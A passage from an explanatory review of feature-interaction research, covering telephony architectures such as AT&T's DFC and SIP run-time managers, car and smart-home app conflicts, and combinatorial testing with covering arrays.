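The team found very few bugs in the features' own code, and adding features in later releases was easy. Most maintenance problems came from connecting the system to other companies' equipment, such as switches, gateways and telephone adaptors. These problems arose often, and Bond and colleagues blame them on the immaturity of internet telephony. This pattern is also roughly what one would expect if the rules worked, since they constrain only the boxes. The team dealt with many of the faults by writing extra boxes as adaptors, which it could remove once the equipment improved.

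The two months are less surprising given that the team had been building an internet version of DFC since 1999 and reused features from earlier services. The engineers also analysed the interactions while settling the requirements and writing the code, rather than relying on the architecture alone to manage them. Performance was a struggle throughout, although it eventually became comparable with that of other systems.

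AT&T later used DFC for its internal teleconferencing service. Cheung and Smith (2009), in *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment*, describe designing that service under two frameworks, an early implementation of DFC and a programming interface called SIP Servlets. The two designs were very different. This is the closest thing to a comparison in the DFC record, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Cheung and Smith attribute the difference partly to how settled the requirements were at the time.

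In 2005 Bond and colleagues called DFC "a radical and unpopular technology" in the industry, including at AT&T, because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards. DFC still influenced its rivals, and the official standard for the servers that run SIP Servlets later incorporated it.

Zave's 2010 evaluation, "Modularity in Distributed Feature Composition", draws on 12 years of experience and the two deployed systems. It sorts feature interactions into five classes and explains how DFC manages each. Like Bond and colleagues, Zave was evaluating her own design, and no second team built the same features for the same customers under another architecture for comparison. The record is good evidence that a large company can run a public service built with DFC. It is much weaker evidence about how many bugs or months DFC saved, because a skilled team with years of reusable code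 might have done well with another design.

### Two comparisons

Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, object that a pipeline makes features react one at a time. A feature may miss an event because an earlier feature absorbed it, and adding a feature may force engineers to reconsider which events the existing features should absorb. Their alternative lets features react together unless they conflict.

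One architecture represents the state of the telephone system as a set of facts, such as who is connected to whom. Each feature has rules that change these facts when certain conditions hold. At every step, a composition operator goes through the rules whose conditions hold, in order of feature priority, and accepts each one unless it conflicts with a rule already accepted. Return Call and voice mail could then both react to the same call, whichever had priority, as long as recording a number and taking a message change different facts.

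A second operator also protects lasting constraints. For example, screening can require that Alice not be connected to anyone on her list, and no lower-priority feature can then break that constraint. A higher-priority feature, such as an emergency call, can break it, but the constraint still applies to lower-priority features.

This approach handles the case that DFC's routing misses. When Bob's forwarding redirects the call, it returns Alice's side to the stage where the network analyses the number, which is now Carol's. Alice's screening checks numbers at that stage, so it ends the call and plays an announcement. But features need a common set of facts about both ends of the call, which may be hard to arrange when different companies run them.

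Someone still has to rank the features. Hay and Atlee easily found a ranking for those in the Bellcore benchmark that gave results that seemed reasonable, but the trial was informal and they judged their own choices. They planned a proper experiment to compare the results with what users expect.

In *Feature-Oriented Modelling in BIP*, Bocovich and Atlee measured how much work it takes to add features under three designs. BIP (Behaviour, Interaction, Priority) is a language for modelling systems built from components. They modelled a basic telephone service and five features from the second detection contest (two kinds of forwarding, call waiting, incoming call screening and three-way calling). The "reuse" design attaches each feature to connection points that the basic service already has. The "rewire" design adds new connection points to the basic service for each feature. The third design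 is a pipeline based on DFC, in which every component has one input and one output and all messages have the same format.

The table gives their counts for a model with three users, one of whom has all five features. *Places* are a component's possible states, and *transitions* are the steps between them.

| | Reuse | Rewire | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing items reworked | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Priorities to specify | 26 | 48 | 0 |
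| Kinds of interaction to define | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Transitions in the basic service | 39 | 75 | 43 |
| Places and transitions in the features | 29 | 33 | 63 |

The pipeline needed no rework and no explicit priorities, but its features were about twice as large as in the other designs because each has to interpret general-purpose messages. Bocovich and Atlee found combining the features "almost trivial". They only had to choose the order, which determines, for example, whether the system screens a call before forwarding it. The rework figure of zero excludes the new basic service they had to write before the pipeline could work. A company with a telephone network already in operation would also have to write one before adding its first box.

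## Interactions among services from competing providers

An architecture such as DFC works when one organisation can make every feature follow its rules, as AT&T could for CallVantage. Deregulation of the telephone market weakened this control by requiring established operators to open their networks to other companies, which could then sell their own services to the same customers. Calder and colleagues expected these companies to compete by releasing many services quickly, some of them almost identical.

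They also expected the companies to keep their designs private. An engineer who wanted to check a new forwarding feature against a rival's screening feature would have no specification for the rival's feature and might not know it existed. As Reiff-Marganiec points out, an operator might not encounter another company's feature until it was already running. The older switches were almost as hard to study, because their software was fragile and its documentation was often out of date.

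### One provider or several

Kolberg and Kimbler (2000), in *Service interaction management for distributed services in a deregulated market environment*, argued that the industry's ad hoc ways of handling interactions would no longer be enough. According to Calder and colleagues, they distinguish between services from the same provider and services from different providers. Within one provider, most known methods still work, including the off-line tools from the detection contests, because the provider has its own specifications. Between providers, the only methods left are run-time methods that do not require detailed knowledge of the services.

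Calder and colleagues expected companies to sell services in bundles and to check each bundle before selling it. They doubted that rivals would check each other's products unless a regulator intervened. Checking bundles also does little to expose the conflict in the screening case, where A has screening and B has forwarding, because a check of A's bundle would reveal it only if B bought from the same company.

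### What internet telephony changed

Telephone calls were moving to the internet at about the same time. This removed many of the interactions caused by a shortage of signals, since an internet telephone can, for example, specify who should receive a transferred call. As Lennox and Schulzrinne explain, it can also indicate what kinds of communication it supports, so a voice call to a fax machine fails immediately with an error message.

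Some interactions disappeared because an internet server that uses SIP learns that a line is busy only when the telephone replies, whereas a traditional switch already knows. *Managing feature interactions between distributed SIP call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2007) gives the example of Bob, who refuses calls from Alice and forwards other calls when he is busy. On the old network, both features could react to Alice's call at the same moment. With SIP, screening rejects her call before it reaches Bob's telephone, so the telephone never sends the busy reply that would trigger forwarding.

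Internet telephony also created new interactions because telephones run features themselves, and the network can't override them. For example, traditional networks usually prevent a caller from hanging up on an emergency operator, but an internet provider can do this only if the caller's device allows it. Customers can also write their own features and may not think through the consequences. In Lennox and Schulzrinne's workshop talk, one customer wants a telephone that never rings while the customer is asleep and also wants a wake-up call at 7:30.

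Callers also have less reason to trust the information they receive. An internet address costs little, so somebody whose address is on a screening list can easily get another. Internet telephones can also connect directly to each other, which lets an employee bypass the server an employer uses to block certain calls. Lennox and Schulzrinne think the employer would need a firewall to prevent this.

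### Cooperative and adversarial interactions

Lennox and Schulzrinne call an interaction *cooperative* when everyone involved would consider the others' features reasonable and would prefer to avoid the conflict. Their main example involves *forking*, in which a server sends one call to several telephones at once and connects the first to answer. Suppose Bob has telephones at work and at home, and a second company provides voice mail for the home telephone.

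1. Alice calls Bob, and his server sends the call to both telephones.
2. Bob is at work, where his telephone starts to ring. His home telephone forwards the call to voice mail.
3. Voice mail answers immediately. The server connects Alice to it and cancels the call to Bob's office.

Alice can't reach Bob this way, although he is sitting next to a ringing telephone and everybody wants the call to succeed. Lennox and Schulzrinne suggest that her telephone should signal that she wants to speak to a person. Voice mail would then reply that nobody is available, and the office telephone would keep ringing. The drawback is that everyone who writes a service has to take account of such requests, and a request has no effect if the service at the other end doesn't recognise the category it specifies.

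In an *adversarial* interaction, the people involved want different things, and one may try to get round another's feature. A telemarketer who changes address to avoid Bob's screening is an obvious case. A harder one arises when Alice has a good reason to call Bob anonymously and Bob wants to block certain callers. On the old network, both could have what they wanted:

1. Alice's call reaches the switch with her number attached.
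2. The switch checks the number against Bob's list.
3. If she is not on the list, his telephone rings, but the switch does not display her number.

This works because Alice and Bob both trust the telephone company. On the internet there may be no company that both trust, so Alice's safest choice is to leave out her identity and call through an anonymising server. Bob's screening then has no identity to check, so he has to accept every anonymous call or reject them all.

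Lennox and Schulzrinne propose signed certificates as stronger proof of identity, because they are harder to replace than addresses. This could stop the telemarketer, but only if Bob refused every call without a certificate, and in 2000 too few callers had one for this to be practical. It would not help Alice, who wants to conceal what the certificate would prove. More explicit messages work well for the voice mail problem, where everyone benefits from telling the truth, but poorly when somebody benefits from lying.

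### Managing interactions during a call

Many run-time methods use a *feature manager*, a program that monitors the messages between features and the network and can intervene. The simplest kind looks up what to do in a table. In a system by Homayoon and Sing, which Calder and colleagues describe, the manager checks the status of one feature and then allows or forbids another. For instance, it might prevent forwarding on busy from starting while call waiting is handling a call. Somebody has to write the table entries for each pair of features in advance, which requires information that competing companies keep private.

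Another kind of manager collects its own information. Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed environment, recorded its behaviour as a "signature", and stored the signature in a database for the manager to use during live calls. The method can even handle an old switch that nobody fully understands, by treating the whole switch as one feature. But the database grows with every new service. In *Feature Interactions Problem Statement*, Crespo and Logrippo (2008) also consider the closed environment impractical on the internet. Presumably, a feature that a customer wrote this morning would have to be run there before anyone could use it safely.

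Marples and Magill's *rollback* manager needs no prior information about particular features. It assumes that there is an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. If a call arrives for a customer with both call waiting and forwarding on busy, it goes roughly like this:

1. The manager passes the event to both features and holds back their responses.
2. Both respond, so the manager treats this as an interaction.
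3. It explores the possible outcomes, returning the features to their earlier state between attempts.
4. It chooses one outcome and lets those messages through.

The manager can return a feature to an earlier state by starting a fresh copy or restarting the feature and replaying the messages. Reiff-Marganiec assumes that features have no side effects beyond a few well-known facts, such as whether a line is busy. A feature that has already charged a credit card would break this assumption. The original system had only a crude way to choose between outcomes, and it worked only where a single point controlled the call, which is realistic for a company's private exchange but not for a public network.

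Reiff-Marganiec extended the method to several points of control and automated the choice of outcome. The new version removes undesirable outcomes and ranks the rest by rules, such as preferring outcomes that satisfy more features. It works better if the manager has information about what the messages mean, and there may not be time to explore every possibility during a live call.

The remaining approach is *negotiation*. Each feature has an agent, a program that represents its goals, and the agents exchange proposals until they all accept an outcome. In some versions, a separate negotiator suggests compromises or makes the decision. Mitel used a related design in its MediaPath product, where agents write their intentions in a shared data space that the others can read and change. In another version, by Amer and colleagues, each agent rates how desirable an outcome is from 0 to 100, and the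 highest score wins a conflict.

Negotiation requires features that can communicate with each other, which was very difficult on the old telephone network. It also requires a shared way to describe goals, and someone has to specify in advance which goals conflict. Calder and colleagues thought internet telephony would make negotiation much more promising. I am less sure about the scoring version when competitors write the agents, because a company could give its own feature a score of 100 every time.

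Few of these systems were implemented in industry. In 2003, Calder and colleagues found only two industrial implementations, MediaPath and an experimental platform called the Touring Machine. They speculated that companies had managed well enough by handling interactions at design time and that changing the network cost too much.

### Testing the Kolberg–Magill method

Kolberg and Magill developed a method that requires very little information about each service. A description states who triggers the service, which connection somebody first attempted, and which connection results. Suppose B forwards calls to C, and C refuses calls from A:

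B's forwarding: triggered by B; (A, B) → (A, C)

C's screening: triggered by C; (A, C) → (A, treatment)

A *treatment* is an announcement or tone that a caller hears instead of reaching a person. Forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which is the one that screening blocks, so the two services interact. Kolberg and Magill use five rules to find such cases:

1. The same person triggers both services, and these start from the same connection or produce the same one. Call waiting and forwarding on busy are an example.
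2. Each service starts from the connection that the other produces, as when B and C forward to each other.
3. One service produces a connection that the other sends to a treatment, as in the example above.
4. One service forwards a call and the other returns it, so somebody may get a call back from a person they never rang.
5. The caller's service sends a call to a treatment before the other person's service can act on it.

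Each service has a wrapper, called a *cocoon*, that adds the service's description to the call's SIP messages whenever the service acts. When a later service acts on the same call, its cocoon compares the two descriptions. If the services interact, only one can take effect. Here, the cocoon could discard the result of C's screening or send a message back to A's telephone, which would place the call again with B's forwarding disabled. This requires no central manager, and equipment that doesn't recognise the descriptions ignores them.

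The 2007 laboratory test used pairs drawn from nine services: two kinds of forwarding, screening of outgoing and incoming calls, voice mail, automatic ringback, do-not-disturb, group ringing and hotline (which dials a fixed number). Kolberg and Magill wrote simple prototypes because they could not buy ready-made services. They placed the services on servers and telephones and tested some pairs in more than one arrangement.

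The method handled every interaction Kolberg and Magill tried between services on different machines. It missed only cases where both services were on the same server. If incoming call screening acts first and rejects a call, the other service never starts, so its cocoon never makes the comparison. They suggest that this may not be a real interaction, since the server runs services in a fixed order that might reflect the customer's priorities. That is reasonable if the customer chose the order, but less so if the provider did.

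To detect the conflict between A's screening and B's forwarding, A's server has to find out who finally answered. A standard SIP reply doesn't reliably contain that person's public address, so Kolberg and Magill added a field to the message. In their demonstration, the system detected the conflict and then disabled the screening, which connected the caller to the barred number. They counted this as a successful resolution because choosing which service should give way was outside the experiment's scope. The results are good evidence that the method can detect and stop known conflicts, but they do not show that customers would get the outcome they wanted.

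The rules were also originally meant for use before deployment. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) describes an earlier version that served as a filter, flagging pairs of services for closer analysis. That analysis could include asking someone whether the change in behaviour was desirable, which isn't possible during a live call.

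*Handling Distributed Feature Interactions in Enterprise SIP Application Servers*, by Kolberg, Buford and colleagues, describes a later test of 32 features. Many had identical descriptions (eleven, for example, simply diverted an incoming call), so the researchers sorted the features into nine groups and compared the groups. The rules flagged 30 of the 45 possible pairings, counting each group with itself. A much smaller share of actual calls would cause trouble, because features often act only under particular conditions, such as when a line is busy or a number is on a list.

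The new version could also describe conference calls. If A added B and C to a conference but B refused calls from C, the method found the conflict by checking each pair of participants. It applied the rules before a feature acted, because a feature that has changed something elsewhere can be difficult to undo. This solved the problem of the missed interactions as long as both features were on the same server, because the server's application router, a component based on DFC, could compare all the features it had selected before running any of them.

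Kolberg and colleagues don't report how many interactions the method misses or how many false alarms it raises, but they do explain where it would fail. Many companies put a *session border controller* at the edge of their network to hide internal addresses. The controller removes the descriptions that the method relies on, because these could reveal who works at the company and which features those employees use. Each company can still check its own services, but interactions between two companies' services may go undetected. The controller could pass on some of the information, but this would reduce privacy.

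### Who is responsible for the conflict

Crespo and Logrippo describe an email failure that shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. Bob forwards his email to Carl, who is away and has turned on automatic replies. Alice writes to Bob, and his server forwards her message to Carl. Carl's server sends its reply to Bob instead of Alice, and Bob's server forwards it back to Carl. Carl's server detects the loop and discards the message, so Alice never learns that Carl is away.

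If different companies run the two servers, it is unclear which should fix the problem, since each can reasonably say that its own feature works. Carl's provider could send the reply to Alice, but Bob might not want her to know where his email goes. Bob's provider could stop forwarding automatic replies, which would end the loop but still leave Alice uninformed.

In 2003, Calder and colleagues asked who should be responsible for handling conflicts between telephone services from competing providers, and left the question open. It could be the service providers, the suppliers who built the services, the network operator or the customers themselves. The choice affects the technical design. If the operator is responsible, the interface through which other companies reach the network is a natural place to manage conflicts, whereas if the providers are responsible, each service may need its own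 way to deal with them. Billing made the question more urgent, because an error that was once a minor matter within one company could now cost another company money. Calder and colleagues expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to decide the answer.

Between 1995 and 1997, the European project EURESCOM P509, whose partners included Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia, proposed two business roles. As Kolberg and Magill describe them, a "service integrator" would handle interactions within one provider's services, and a "service mediator" would handle those between providers. The mediator would still need specifications from rival companies and some authority to make one of them change its product.

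The company networks in the later Kolberg test suggest a practical solution to part of the problem. Whoever runs the server decides which features it includes and in what order they act, even if several suppliers wrote them. That organisation can therefore resolve conflicts on its own equipment, but not on anyone else's.

In 2008, Crespo and Logrippo submitted their problem statement as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They argued that no central body could resolve interactions on the internet and that the computers involved would have to cooperate and exchange information. Lennox and Schulzrinne had already pointed out in 2000 that this is difficult because the organisations that run those computers may be competitors or may not know about each other.

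## Studies of cars and smart homes

The parts of a car or a house can interact without exchanging messages when one part changes something physical that another measures, such as speed, temperature, movement or the state of a door lock. This can happen even when the designers never planned a connection between the parts.

Atlee's lecture slides *Feature Modularity* (2014) describe a car with an anti-theft system and an accident response system. The anti-theft system locks the doors and sounds an alarm if somebody touches the car. After a crash, the accident response system deploys the airbags, stops the fuel pump, disconnects the battery, unlocks the doors and calls for help. Because the crash sensors measure an impact but not its cause, a thief who strikes the bumper hard enough can make the car unlock its doors, even though both systems are working as designed. The alarm may also go quiet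 if it runs off the main battery.

Features can interact through the car's speed in the same way. In a 2015 version of the talk, also called *Feature Modularity*, Atlee combines cruise control with traction control, which brakes wheels that are slipping. Cruise control increases engine power to maintain the set speed, and the driver feels a sudden acceleration on a slippery road. The remedy on the slide is to advise drivers not to use cruise control in such conditions.

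### Searching a simulator for failures

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) tests two versions of a driver-assistance system from the company IEE. Both versions have four features: cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four can request braking or acceleration, so an *integration component* decides which commands to carry out, using different rules in each version.

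Good rules are hard to write. Suppose the car ahead speeds up to get through a traffic light that is about to turn red. Cruise control would speed up to follow it, but sign recognition would brake. Braking is sensible if the car can stop safely, but that depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind.

The researchers connected the system to PreScan, a physics-based driving simulator. Each test set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. One simulation could take several minutes, so the researchers used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising tests. A test was more promising the further it got through three stages:

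1. The integration component reaches a particular branch of its decision rules.
2. It overrides a feature with a less safe command, such as weaker braking.
3. The car violates the requirement for which that feature is responsible, such as not hitting a pedestrian.

A violation counted as an interaction failure only if it disappeared when the responsible feature ran alone. This applies the formal definition of a feature interaction to each test. The table shows how many failures each kind of search found in 12 hours, averaged over 20 runs.

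| Stages that guided the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every run of every search reached all the branches of the integration component, so engineers who stopped testing once they had covered every branch would have missed most of these failures.

The researchers showed IEE's experts four of the failures, chosen at random. The experts had not known about these failures, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and found ways to change the rules to avoid them. This is good evidence that the search finds real design faults, although four is a small sample. There may be fewer separate faults than failures, because the search looks for a violation of each requirement at each branch, and one bad rule could cause several violations. The same researchers later worked on repairing such faults automatically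 in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020).

### Merging requests for the brakes

A fixed precedence, like the one that orders telephone features in DFC, lets one feature override the others. But car features often request quantities, such as an amount of brake pressure, which a program can combine. *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) gives each shared variable its own rule for merging requests, regardless of which features they come from.

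One rule for brake pressure sorts requests into three categories: those from safety features, those that assist the driver's own braking, and the rest. It uses only the requests in the highest category that contains any. If one safety feature requests 40 units of pressure and another requests 60, both requests are in the same category, so the ranking of categories does not determine which to use.

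- If the car is steady, the rule applies the larger value, 60.
- If the car is swaying beyond a set threshold, the rule applies the average, 50, on the assumption that several features are trying to correct the sway.
- If no safety feature requests braking, the rule applies the largest request that assists the driver.

Suppose the driver also stamps on the brake, and a feature that shortens the stopping distance requests 80. The rule as written ignores this request and applies 60 or 50, because safety requests come first. That is probably not what the driver wants. Bocovich and Atlee wanted to know whether engineers could express useful rules in their language, and they said they were not judging whether their own rules were the right ones.

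Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 car features and found only six variables that more than one feature could change. Six rules for merging commands, one per variable, were therefore enough, although 24 features make 276 pairs. An engineer who adds a feature only has to choose a category for its requests, unless the feature controls something new. They also prove that the merged commands never contradict each other. Brake pressure, for example, can't be set to two different values at the same moment, but the single value chosen could still be dangerous.

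A separate rule for each variable also misses physical connections between variables. Brake pressure affects acceleration, for example, and Bocovich and Atlee warn that anti-lock brakes and cruise control could make a car shudder by repeatedly reversing each other's effect.

Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, addressed some of these problems. In their design, the steering rule sends its result to the speed rule, which can then slow the car for a bend. Features can also request limits instead of exact values. In one simulation, cruise control was set to 100 km/h while a speed limiter enforced 90. When the limiter requested a target speed, it acted only after the car had exceeded the limit, and the speed kept fluctuating. The car ran more smoothly when the limiter requested an upper bound.

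They tested 15 features in PreScan. In the most demanding scenario, a slower vehicle cut in front of the car, which braked to a safe distance and then would not change lanes while another vehicle was in its blind spot. These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote the features themselves from public descriptions and compared their method only with simpler versions of it. They also had no direct control over the brakes in PreScan, so they could not include anti-lock braking, one of the two features in the shuddering example.

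The speed rule chooses the smallest acceleration that any feature requests, because slowing down is more likely to be safe. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues make a similar assumption when they count weaker braking as less safe. The assumption is usually reasonable, but sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and their simulated road had no car following behind.

### How one household app sets off another

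Many smart homes run on *trigger-action apps*, which carry out an action when some event occurs. People can download these apps or write their own on platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings. One app's action can be another's trigger, as in this example from Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018), in *Soteria*:

1. A smoke alarm app detects smoke and turns on a light.
2. Another app responds to the light by switching the house from "away" mode to "home" mode.
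3. A third app responds to the change of mode by locking the front door.

The door therefore locks during a fire. A program can find this chain in the apps' code because the code specifies the device or setting that triggers each app. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) separates such direct effects from those that pass through the home environment, as when a heater changes the reading of a temperature sensor. The second kind is harder to find because the heater app's code contains no reference to temperature. In an example from *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023), one app turns on a heater after 18:00 and another opens a window when the room is hotter than 85°F (29°C), so the window opens if the heater runs for long enough.

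Apps can also interact through water. Celik and colleagues describe a smoke alarm app that opens a valve to supply the fire sprinklers, and a leak detector that shuts off the water supply when it senses water. In a fire, the leak detector senses water from the sprinklers and shuts off their supply.

### Checking collections of apps

Soteria is a program that translates apps into finite-state models and runs a model checker on them. Celik and colleagues used it to check 65 SmartThings apps (35 from the official collection and 30 from a user forum) against 35 properties. Some properties were specific, such as "the door must always be locked when the user is not home". Others applied to any app, such as a rule that one event must not turn the same switch both on and off.

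Nine apps (14 percent) violated a property on their own, all of them from the forum. The researchers then formed 28 groups of apps that somebody might install together. Three groups (11 percent) had 11 violations between them. All three contained official apps, none of which had failed alone. In one group, two official apps gave the same switch conflicting commands when a sensor detected that something had opened. The official review, which takes a couple of months, may work well for single apps, but it cannot catch faults that appear only when apps run together.

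Celik and colleagues checked every reported violation by hand and found no false alarms. On a separate set of 17 deliberately flawed apps, Soteria found 17 of the 20 known violations and gave one false alarm.

A correctly reported violation may still be something the owner wants. When the researchers asked on the SmartThings forum about the nine failing apps, one user said that an alarm for the absence of water was useful at Christmas, when the trees needed watering. Another said that lights switching on and off in an empty house could make it look occupied. The violations in the groups also varied in seriousness. Some apps merely turned on a switch that was already on, while others could turn off a security system or smoke detector when the house changed mode.

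*IoTSan* (2018) reports a larger test, with 150 SmartThings apps in 76 configurations. The tool translates the apps into Promela, the language Calder and Miller used for telephone features, and checks them with the SPIN model checker. It found 147 violations, which covered 20 of the 45 safety properties the researchers had proposed. App interactions caused 135 of the violations, and device or communication failures caused the other 12. Some configurations must have had more than one violation, so the total does not show what share of homes is at risk.

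Both studies show that apps people can install can reach bad states together, but they can't show how often this harms anyone. A model checker reports a possible sequence of events however rarely it would happen, and the researchers chose the app combinations instead of sampling real households. The same limit applies to the car studies, where the search deliberately looks for collisions. To learn about harm, investigators need records of what happened to real users, such as accident reports.

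### Measuring physical effects

A tool that covers physical effects must account for their strength. If it treats every source of heat as able to open the window, it will raise false alarms about the oven. If it models only the intended effects of each device, it may miss interactions like the one described in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021). A robot vacuum cleaner starts when the owner leaves home, a motion sensor detects it, and an app meant to welcome the owner unlocks the patio door.

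The heating rate assumed in a model matters as well. Ozmen and colleagues mention an earlier model in which a heater takes eight hours to warm a room by 1°C. *TAPFixer* (2024), a tool for detecting and repairing faults in home automation, uses 15 to 20 minutes for the same rise with a thermostat in heating mode, based on earlier studies and measurements in a home. If the room in the window example starts at 20°C and warms steadily, the window would open after about three days at the slower rate, and it might be reasonable to leave the interaction out of the analysis. At the faster rate, the window would open two or three hours after the heater came on.

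Ozmen and colleagues built a tool called IoTSeer that models each device's physical effects with equations and adds up the effects of several devices. It collects about 30 minutes of data for each device to fit the equations to a particular house, then searches for violations. The researchers tested it in a real house with 14 controllable devices, six sensors and 39 apps from popular platforms. IoTSeer found 16 violations, and they reproduced all of them in the house. Earlier methods found only two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms.

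This is stronger evidence than a model alone, because the physical effects really occurred. But it comes from one house, and the researchers set up the tests. The results could also change if somebody moved a heater away from the temperature sensor, so IoTSeer has to update its model when devices move.

*SHACR* (2026) deals with where devices are and what they depend on, which the apps' code also leaves out. One rule turns off a smart plug at night to save energy, and another turns on a security camera when everyone is away. If the camera gets its power from that plug, the house loses its surveillance, although no rule turns off the camera directly. SHACR gives a language model a map of the home that records the devices' locations, their physical effects and the rules that control them. It aims to find such conflicts before the rules go into use and explain them to people without technical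 training. The map has to stay accurate, though, and plugging the camera in somewhere else can make it wrong.

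## How many components a fault involves

The organisers of the second telephone contest encouraged teams to look for interactions among three features, which tests of pairs can miss. A fault could in principle require four components, or ten, and the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size. Engineers therefore want to know how large a group they need to test.

The *interaction order* of a fault is the smallest number of components or settings that must be present together for it to appear. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, give an example with three conditions. As code, it might look like this:

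```
if pressure < 10:
    if volume > 300:
        if velocity == 5:
            (faulty line)
```

The program reaches the faulty line only if all three conditions hold, so the fault has order 3. A tester who tries low pressure with high volume, but at some other velocity, will see nothing wrong.

### Counting conditions in failure reports

If every fault in a system were triggered by a combination of n or fewer settings, and each setting had only a few possible values, testing all combinations of values for every n settings would be as good as testing everything. Nobody can know n in advance, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, proposed estimating it from the failure history of similar systems.

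They knew of only three earlier studies that had tried to count the conditions needed to trigger a failure. The smallest covered one screen of a database program with two known faults, and tests of all pairs found both. In another, Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of US medical device recalls. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information for a count. In three of the 109, the failure needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

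In the third study, *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002), Kuhn and Reilly read 194 bug reports from the Mozilla web browser and 171 from the Apache web server, and counted the conditions each report gave for reproducing the fault. For example, one Mozilla report was about a "subscribe" window that is blank until the user enters a search term. They counted this as one condition because opening the window is enough to reproduce the fault. Some reports were too vague to classify, and others described user errors.

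Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a scientific data collection system that NASA was still developing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the combined results and two further data sets. The table shows the percentage of faults that needed at most the given number of conditions.

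| Software | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

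The last row is weaker evidence about real faults, because researchers planted the errors in that software. In the other rows, tests of all pairs would miss 3 to 38 percent of the faults, and the highest order is six.

The data are inconclusive on whether testing and use, which remove simple faults, leave products already on the market with mostly complicated ones. The medical devices were on the market and had a larger share of faults at order 2 or below than any of the projects still in development. The network security products were also on the market, but their faults were harder to trigger.

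Later data have not raised the maximum. The 2010 guide also reports on 3,045 vulnerabilities that let an attacker put a system out of service. A single condition could trigger 93 percent of them, and none needed more than three. By 2019, Kuhn and colleagues had ten data sets, including several from database software, and none contained a failure that involved more than six variables. NIST's *Our Research Program* says the evidence covers thousands of failure reports. Testing researchers still rely on this evidence, although *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives the number of parameters as "generally fewer than 6", which leaves out the browser and server faults that needed exactly six.

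One possible reason the numbers are so low is that programs rarely test many variables at once. Of the 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software analyzed in the 2010 guide, about 74 percent contained one variable and 98 percent contained three or fewer, but 19 conditions contained more than six variables, including one with 19. This explanation is incomplete because branches can be nested. In the code above, each branch tests a single variable, but the fault depends on three.

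### Many combinations in one test

A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. For three on/off switches and t = 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But no test has all three switches on, so a fault that needs all three would go unnoticed.

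The number of tests saved grows with the number of switches. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. They form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight settings, making 960 combinations to cover. Since each test covers 120 of these at once, 13 tests can cover them all. The 2010 guide also describes a panel with 34 switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every combination of three switches, and 85 to cover every combination of four.

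A system with 100 optional components has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 1.19 billion groups of six. Each test switches every component on or off, so it covers one on/off combination for every group, and the groups don't need separate tests. A group of six has 64 such combinations, so covering them all for every group takes at least 64 tests. The real number is higher, because later tests inevitably repeat some combinations already covered.

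In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the interaction order. The number therefore grows slowly as settings are added, but quickly as v or t increases. When t = 6, going from two values per setting to six raises vᵗ from 64 to 46,656.

The guide estimates the testing time for an Android app that has to run on phones with different keyboards, screens and so on, with 172,800 configurations in all. At 15 minutes each, testing them all would take one person about 24 years. Covering all pairs takes 29 configurations, or about a day. Covering all groups of four takes 625, or about a month, and covering all groups of six takes 9,168, or more than a year. A company could easily justify testing all pairs but might hesitate to test all groups of six.

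Covering arrays have done well in practice. Kuhn and colleagues report a case in which graduate students in Texas used them to retest four software packages from a subway control system. The company's 438 tests had found seven bugs. The students' 296 tests found 22, although they missed one of the company's seven.

A more direct check used a standard for how web pages respond to events such as mouse clicks. NIST already had 36,626 tests for it, which covered every combination of a chosen set of values, so researchers could compare the smaller sets with the full one:

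| Combinations covered | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 702 | 27 |
| Groups of three | 1,342 | 27 |
| Groups of four | 1,818 | 72 |
| Groups of five | 2,742 | 72 |
| Groups of six | 4,227 | 72 |

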